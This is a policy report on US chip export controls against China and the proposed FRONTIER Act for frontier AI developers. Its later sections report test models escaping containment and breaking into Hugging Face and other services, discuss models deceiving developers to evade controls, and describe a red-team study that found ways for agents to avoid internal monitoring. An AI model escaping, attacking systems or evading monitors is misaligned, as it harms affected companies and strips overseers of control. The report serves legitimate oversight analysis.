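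If the company diverted only five chips, they would be hard to distinguish at first from chips with ordinary faults. The diverted chips would still be missing a month later, when most of the faulty ones had come back online. Tracking is therefore best at catching large or lasting diversions, which also matter most for training frontier models.

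## Have chip controls worked, and do they make AI safer?

Chip controls could sharply limit China's compute without making AI safer. Measuring their effect on compute mostly means counting chips, although smuggled chips are hard to count. Whether the controls improve safety depends more on what American developers and officials do with any lead the controls give them.

### How much compute does China have?

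ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total number of AI chips that Chinese companies can use, whether they bought, built, smuggled or rented them. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which measures a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers relative to Nvidia's H100.

| Source of compute | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
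| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer also estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the compute that China's models need for training and everyday use. That is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide.

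Other published estimates of China's share are lower, mostly because they count fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and finds that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's total is similar, at about 9%, when rented chips are excluded.

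The Chinese developer Moonshot trains on rented chips and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the distance.

### Huawei's output

Opponents of tighter controls often cite Huawei's growth. The former congressman writing in Townhall notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The figure comes from the research firm IDC, whose data Reuters obtained. Baptista and Pan add in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%, leaving it with 34% of the market and Huawei with 28%. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI compute market,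 according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

IDC counts chips regardless of their performance, though, and Huawei's are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. At that average performance per chip, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 336,000 H100s. Nvidia would produce that much computing power in a little over five days at its projected 2026 rate.

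The main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Half of this year's Huawei chips use a slower kind. About 430,000 others rely on memory that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in during 2025, and Epoch expects those supplies to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, so this shortage is some of the best evidence that a control is working.

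Other controls have failed badly. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* puts them at the equivalent of about a million H100s, more than the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

### Smuggled chips and Megaspeed

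The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000 (CNAS 2025). That many chips would account for about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period, and puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blends two estimates:

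- Indictments and news investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gives a median of about 530,000.
- Multiplying the number of dealers in China's gray market by how much each one sells gives about 700,000.

The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch's central guess is a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%. Separate evidence comes from customs records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Some of that gap may reflect bookkeeping differences, but it is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

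Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in November, accounts for more than a third of the compute in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 seem to be mostly Blackwell chips, with about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

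The government was slow to act. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarize, Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Entity List decision came about a year later, a few weeks after the Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

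Smuggling continues. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, described routes still in use in September, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. But smuggled chips may be less useful than their specifications suggest, because Nvidia won't service large clusters of them.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

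In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. The headline overstated the result, since British and American testers found within a week that K3 was well behind the best US models at hacking. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months, citing an index on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. A recent change to the index's tests had put Chinese models at a slight disadvantage, but American developers had also released much stronger models.

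It may seem odd that a country with perhaps a seventh of the world's AI compute can stay this close. Part of the explanation is that a single training run doesn't need much of it. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token, or small piece of text. The Chinese company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them at a time, so training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 10^25 operations. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Kimi K3 took a little over twice as much, assuming a similar amount of text. That is less than a quarter of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model.

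Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could complete a training run the size of K3's in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of Nvidia's best chips. The controls therefore make training such a model slower and more expensive, but don't prevent it.

Heim compares chips to production lines. A company with few of them can still make an excellent product, but not in large numbers. A chip shortage should therefore be most visible when millions of people try to use a model, and it often has been. In 2025 Moonshot admitted that its new Kimi K2 was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW", according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. This suggests that controls are better at limiting how many copies of a model can run than at preventing a dangerous model from being built.

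### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that chips available in China couldn't make up the difference. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking to rent more computing power in Europe, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

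Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5. A source told Reuters that the new rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027, but that protections against distillation had already delayed it. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in a leaked conversation that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but puts Nvidia's advantage in training at eight to ten times. However, a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

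All these people have reasons to distort the truth. Huawei wants customers, and a developer might exaggerate a shortage to get more government help or to excuse a late model. Moonshot's forecast is more believable because it was internal, but it describes a complete loss of overseas computing, which the new rule doesn't impose.

### Why it is hard to show what the controls caused

Comparing China before and after October 2022 would be misleading, because Nvidia could still legally sell China the H800 for another year, and that chip was nearly as good as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. Heim and Huang argue in *DeepSeek* that real restrictions began only in October 2023, and that their effects take time to appear because developers can keep using their existing data centers. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory similarly delayed the effects.

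Chinese companies also need Beijing's approval to buy Nvidia chips, and Beijing restricted the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in 2025. The 44% fall in Nvidia's shipments therefore reflects both governments' policies. China's share of world compute has fallen partly because American companies have bought so many chips, which they might have done even without controls.

Efficiency gains also make the effect of chip controls harder to judge. When training takes less compute, a developer with few chips can match last year's best model, but one with many chips can use the same methods to build something better. A good Chinese model trained on little compute is therefore weak evidence that compute doesn't matter.

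Distillation also helps to make up for missing chips. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. American companies were tightening their defenses against distillation around the time Washington restricted rented chips, so either could explain a late Chinese model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the distillation defenses to slow updates to existing models first, and the compute limits to matter more for the next generation.

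To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them, how many Nvidia could have supplied, and how fast Huawei would have grown against open competition. They would then need to estimate how much the extra compute would have improved Chinese models.

The number of chips might have been very large. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, values China's AI chip market at $50 billion. At roughly $40,000 each, that would buy 1.25 million of Nvidia's B300s, or about 3.1 million H100-equivalents if each B300 is worth 2.5 H100s. That is more than all the compute ChinaTalk found. Huang has an interest in a high estimate, and Nvidia might not have had that many chips to spare. But CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of the weaker H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it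 could make for itself until at least 2028.

The rule on rented chips may soon allow a better comparison. Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centers more than other developers do, while DeepSeek has been working with Huawei. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down much more than DeepSeek in 2027, the rule is a likely cause, provided the distillation defenses affect all three about equally.

The controls have probably reduced China's compute by a lot, although nobody can say by how much. There is far less evidence that they have widened the gap between Chinese and American models.

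### What the controls cost American companies

The most visible cost of the controls is Nvidia's lost sales in China. In one quarter of 2025, its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, and it sold no H20s in China. Its data center compute revenue was still $33.8 billion, up 50% from a year earlier. When factories can't meet demand, Nvidia can often sell chips to other buyers if it can't sell them in China, so the lost Chinese sales overstate its overall loss.

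The effect of chip controls on market value is harder to measure. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in the days after Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, in a scandal connected with Megaspeed. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips on November 16, and the board reinstated Huang a week later. Investors who sold that week could have been reacting to the rule, the scandal or both.

Controls can also affect buyers outside China. After the November rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Business Times. Customers there now have a reason to look for other suppliers, as satellite buyers did after Congress tightened export rules in 1998.

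Townhall adds that Congress took nearly 15 years to reform those rules. The Defense and State Departments had concluded by then that they were hurting American industry and national security, but the administration couldn't change them on its own because they were written into law. This is a good argument for an expiry date or a review clause in the chip bills.

The satellite comparison is weaker as a prediction about chips, because satellite buyers could turn to capable foreign manufacturers. Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia and can't meet demand at home, so it has little to offer a large customer in Malaysia. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The comparison will become stronger if Huawei or another supplier closes that gap.

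### Would a longer American lead make AI safer?

Supporters of controls often argue that a larger lead would give American developers time to make their systems safe. This argument depends on four claims:

1. The controls lengthen the lead.
2. American developers would use the extra time on safety, and not just on building stronger models.
3. The extra safety work would succeed.
4. The benefit would last after Chinese developers caught up.

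If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would hold only 24% of the time.

The US lead over China hasn't clearly grown so far. It seems to have shrunk on cyber tasks, since AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. The November rule could change this. Suppose each new Chinese flagship starts seven months behind the frontier. With six months between releases, the lag grows from seven months to 13 and averages 10. With 12 months between releases, it grows to 19 and averages 13. If the rule lengthened the gap between releases from six months to 12, it would therefore add about three months to the average lead. It would add more if models trained on less compute also started further behind, and less if another Chinese developer released a strong model in the meantime.

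It is much less clear that American developers would spend three extra months on safety. Their closest rivals are usually other American developers. On the index where the best Chinese model scored 47, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had higher-scoring models. A longer lead over China doesn't give Anthropic more time before OpenAI releases its next model. The government also seems unlikely to make the companies wait, since Trump has said he does not want to rein in superintelligence. A narrow lead over China does still make caution harder. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes a Chinese model drawing praise for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 while the administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

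The extra work is more likely to succeed against some dangers than others. A few months can help a great deal with cyberattacks, because companies can use the best models to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them. There is much less reason to think that three months would be enough to learn to control models more capable than people, especially as frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

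Cyberdefense also has the longest-lasting benefits, since a fixed flaw stays fixed no matter who builds the next model. By contrast, a better way to train obedient models protects people from Chinese systems only if Chinese developers adopt it. They might if American companies published it, but those companies may not want to publish a method that also makes models more useful.

The argument is therefore fairly convincing for cyberattacks and weak for loss of control.

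### Do the controls add to the danger?

Critics say the controls intensify a race by convincing Beijing that it must build everything itself. Chan (2026), of Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If that is right, Washington may be racing toward a goal that Beijing hasn't set. But Chinese companies may have more ambitious goals than officials do. Beijing probably would have pushed for domestic chips even without the controls, since it limited imports of the H20 when it could have had them.

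Scarce compute may also encourage Chinese developers to release their weights. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can let others run its model. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, thinks this is part of why Beijing allows such releases, though he thinks its failure to see the danger matters more, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. This would make AI less safe, because nobody can recall a published model. But scarcity doesn't always lead companies to release their weights, since Alibaba kept those of its larger Qwen 4 private.

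It is hard to tell from the record how the controls have affected cooperation with China. The rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they still discussed AI, though China might have offered more without the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expresses doubt that the controls are good leverage and argues that controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. If so, Washington would gain little by trading them for safety commitments it can't yet verify.

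The controls also do nothing about the risks from American models, such as those behind the 2026 break-ins. They might speed up American development slightly. The January rule on H200 sales puts American customers first, so some of the chips that China can't buy presumably go to the companies closest to building the most dangerous systems.

Supporters can fairly reply that export controls were never meant to regulate American developers. They can add that a safety law would be easier to pass if its opponents couldn't say that China was about to overtake the United States. But Congress hasn't yet passed one.

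## What would a federal law require of frontier developers?

The leading proposal for a federal safety law is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It would mainly require developers to publish plans, report incidents and undergo outside review. Nobody would need permission to train or release a model, but the Commerce Department could order a developer to stop in an emergency.

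### Who the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties depend on the company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
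| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework, hire a yearly auditor, register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor to review its risk controls continuously |

A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier, which leaves a gap. Suppose a startup with less than $50 million in revenue and no rich affiliate spends $20 billion on a model and uses it only for its own research. It wouldn't have to write a risk framework or hire an auditor. It also wouldn't have to publish a report on the model, because that duty begins when a developer gives outsiders access.

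The official in charge must review the compute threshold every two years, taking account of more efficient training, and may raise it but not lower it. If efficiency gains let developers build dangerous models with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. By the estimate cited earlier, training Kimi K3 took less than a quarter of 10^26 operations, so the bill wouldn't cover it.

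That official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. The bill gives CAISI no role, although the sponsors' earlier draft would have had it license the auditors. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules that settle some of the hardest questions, including what a risk framework must contain at a minimum and how independent an assessor must be. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office nonetheless describes this rulemaking power as narrow. The bill provides for fees to run the register of developers but authorizes no money for the rest of the work.

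### Frameworks, model reports and audits

Large developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework within a year of enactment and follow it. The framework is a written procedure for judging and limiting catastrophic risk. For cyberattacks, for instance, it would explain how much hacking ability the developer considers dangerous, how the developer tests for that ability, and how the results affect decisions to release the model or use it internally. It would also have to cover the security of the model's weights and the response to incidents.

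The duty to follow the framework would legally bind companies to promises they can now drop at will. A developer could respond by promising less, since it chooses its own risk thresholds, subject to whatever minimum the under secretary sets. It could also weaken the framework later if it published a justification within 30 days.

The yearly audit checks only whether the developer complied with its framework, so a developer that followed a bad framework could still receive a favorable report. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions.

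Model reports would closely resemble the system cards that leading developers already publish. They would describe a model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, and how much outsiders took part in those assessments. The main change is that knowingly false statements would be illegal. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to explain why and send the under secretary the full version. Large developers would also send the under secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

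A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that barely qualifies as very large spends about $9 million a day on AI development, so the maximum fine for one violation would add about 11% to its daily costs. The same fine would more than double the daily costs of a company that barely qualifies as large, which spends about $900,000 a day.

The bill does little for employees who want to report their own company. They could confidentially report a critical safety incident, as any member of the public could, but the bill wouldn't protect them from being fired for it. The sponsors dropped whistleblower protections that were in the earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, slightly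 overstates the problem when it says whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation.

### What OpenAI would have had to report

The week the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, as saying that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The case is a good test of the bill's definitions, assuming at least one of the models took more than 10^26 operations to train.

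The models' conduct fits two parts of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. But the risk must also reach the bill's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. None of the incidents that leading labs recently disclosed came close to that much harm, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The attack was therefore not a catastrophe, but it may be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because a model that attacks one company unsupervised might attack a hospital network next.

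The duty to report depends on a separate definition, that of a critical safety incident. An event needs to fit only one of its four parts:

| Critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights | Only if the attack reached such weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that came true | No, the harm was far too small |
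| Loss of control of a frontier model | Very probably |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Perhaps, if it hid its actions and the test wasn't designed to provoke deception |

The bill doesn't define loss of control or require any minimum damage. OpenAI could argue that it kept control because it could still shut the models down, but that would be hard to defend when the models had left their test environment and broken into another company.

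OpenAI would have had to send the under secretary a confidential report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe there had been an incident. The report would have given the date, explained why the event counted as an incident, and noted whether it involved internal use. State attorneys general who had opted in would have received it too. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which seems unlikely, OpenAI would also have had to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. OpenAI could have amended its report when it learned that the models had also got into four other services, but the bill sets no deadline for amendments.

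The bill would not have required OpenAI to tell the public, or even Hugging Face. The under secretary would publish only anonymized totals in an annual report to Congress and the president, starting in January 2028. OpenAI did disclose this attack, so the public would have learned little more under the bill. The duty to report would be more useful for incidents a developer would rather keep quiet.

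The bill's list of what a framework must cover also omits keeping models contained during tests. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that people were treating the escape as a mistake to learn from, without new rules to prevent another. A milder version of that complaint could be made about the July bill. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted to add language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

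### How independent verification would work

An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private assessor licensed by the under secretary. Unlike the yearly auditor, it would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. To qualify for a license, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its methods and how it would keep them up to date.

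A developer would have to give its IVO access to any records, systems and staff that the IVO reasonably needed for its work. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for the developer to get a finding softened before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the fixes were adequate. The developer would then publish a redacted report.

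The IVO would have to decide whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected loss is $10 billion. Its safeguards would be acceptable if its expected benefits came to $20 billion. The expected loss and benefits would both be guesses, and the people who benefited might not be those harmed by the disaster.

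ARI objects that developers would make this calculation themselves when deciding whether to release a dangerous model. The IVO would apply the same standard, but developers wouldn't need its approval for each release, and its judgment might come months later.

One weakness of the July text is that a developer could face fines for denying an IVO access or failing to respond to its report, but not for ignoring its recommendations. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. For anything less urgent, the government could ask for another assessment but couldn't order the developer to fix the problem. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but wants officials to have ways to act earlier.

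The system would also start slowly. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of December. If the first IVO got its license six months after that, developers would have until mid-2029 to hire one, and the first reports might not arrive until the end of that year. The bill's limits on state law would apply from the start.

### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the closest the bill comes to a pause, though it applies to one developer's models at a time. The process has several stages:

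1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there isn't time.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
4. With a written finding, the secretary can issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal of up to 90 days requires a new finding based on the current facts.
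5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

An order could therefore keep a model off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to renew it. During the first 45 days, courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. The hearing would offer some protection, but the secretary would be judging their own order.

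An order could be as specific as blocking certain customers or requiring a certain safeguard. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by renaming the model. It couldn't recall weights that other people had already downloaded. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

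The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A model could present such a chance today even if the disaster were years away. A secretary who wanted to act could read the definition broadly, and the courts would eventually have to decide whether that reading was right.

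The June controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable lasted 18 days. Under the bill, a provisional order could have covered the whole dispute without any judge reviewing it. But the Commerce Department would have had to give a preliminary reason, state the conditions for lifting the order and notify Congress within three days. If the department had published relevant test methods, it would have needed a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order.

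The bill would also prevent any other part of the government, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could probably still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival, so the clause is likely to lead to disputes over the government's real reason.

### Trahan's November outline

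The revised outline would send assessors into the companies. Kasanmascheff reports that it covers developers that spent at least $5 billion on AI development in the preceding 36 months, half the July figure. The report mentions no revenue test. If there is none, the startup that spends $20 billion on a model for its own use would need an assessor after all.

The assessors would work on site, with access to internal models and staff, and judge the developer's controls separately for each category of catastrophic risk. Developers would choose their assessors until a category had enough licensed assessors, after which the Commerce Department would assign them. If a developer's response to a recommendation fell short and the problem persisted, the department could order it to act after notice and a hearing, which closes the most serious gap in the July text.

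The outline would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues. Developers do this work before release, so ordinary model reports would come too late to reveal it. The July bill covers internal use generally but sets no specific duties for AI research done by AI.

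Obernolte had not signed on to the changes as of December 1, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Trahan's office promised the full text when it published the outline, according to Targeted News Service, but had not released it ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The outline would also let stronger state laws stand, unlike the July bill.

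In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. Because the two main sponsors have split and there is no final text, a vote before this Congress ends looks very unlikely. The split also makes the bill less appealing, since a Democratic House could pass Trahan's version, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

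### Would private assessors be tough enough?

Fathom argues that AI changes too quickly for Congress to write testing methods into law. A law that required developers to monitor their models' written reasoning, for example, could soon be requiring a bad test. Competing assessors could improve their methods without waiting for new legislation, and the government could revoke the license of any assessor that did poor work. Under the July bill, the under secretary would have to revoke an assessor's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. Private assessors could also pay more than the government does.

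The bill's auditing provisions persuaded some people who had doubted the earlier draft. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, who called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted improvements.

The main worry is that developers would choose and pay their assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and could switch agencies if they didn't like the grades. The market for AI assessors would be tiny. If six developers shared three assessors equally, an assessor that lost one client would lose half its income. The July text doesn't prevent a developer from replacing a strict assessor with a lenient one.

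The bill tries to counter this pressure by making assessors disclose their funding and leaving detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. The Government Accountability Office would report on the market each year. An assessor would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't carry out.

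That last threat is weaker than it looks, because catastrophes are rare even when safeguards are bad. Suppose a badly protected model has a 2% chance of causing a visible disaster each year. An assessor that approved two such models would have about an 82% chance of going five years without a disaster (0.98^10). The bill also protects assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Small nonprofits might refuse the work without some protection, but this much protection removes one of the usual reasons to be careful.

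The November outline proposes that the Commerce Department assign assessors, which would largely keep developers from shopping for a friendly one. A smaller problem is that an administration could then assign lenient assessors to companies it liked. Choosing at random among qualified assessors would deal with both problems.

Another difficulty is that this profession barely exists. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, found that the proposal relied on audit methods and certified assessors that aren't available yet. The FRONTIER Act also relies on them.

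Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntarily trying something similar. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

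These arrangements are too new to have much of a record, but an earlier project at OpenAI is encouraging. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the tests began. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

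So outsiders with deep access can find serious problems quickly, and a developer may fix them. But OpenAI had invited these researchers and could have ended the project. A harder test will come when an assessor's findings would delay a valuable release. A law would help most then, because the developer couldn't respond by withdrawing access.

### What the reports and audits would reveal

The public would get frameworks, model reports and redacted audits, making it easier to compare developers and notice when one weakened its promises. The government would also get incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and could request the full assessments and their supporting material.

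Assessors would have the most access. An IVO could demand the usage records that CAISI has no power to obtain, if its assessment reasonably required them. It could also examine models before release, including ones that a developer never planned to sell.

Incident reports would be harder to interpret. A developer has to report only the incidents it learns about, so the company that monitors its models most carefully may report the most. A company that reports none might be safer, or it might not be monitoring its models closely. Before METR's tests, an agent that misbehaved during one of OpenAI's unmonitored training runs might never have appeared in a report. The under secretary could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to include a minimum standard of monitoring, and assessors could check that developers met it.

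### Rival federal bills

Some proposals would give the government a larger role in testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT), would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and have the department report to Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Government testers wouldn't depend on fees from developers, but they would face the same hiring problems and political pressure as CAISI.

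Two other proposals, neither of which has been introduced as a bill, would require checks before AI systems are released. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would keep the most capable models off the market until an independent auditor confirmed that they met federal standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, and high-risk systems to get federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

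Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a draft bill aimed at a wider range of harms. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes regular risk assessments and a duty of care that would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. This duty could cover harms far too small for the FRONTIER Act, but courts or regulators would have to work out what it required of a frontier developer.

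In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released their own outline, according to Lau and colleagues.

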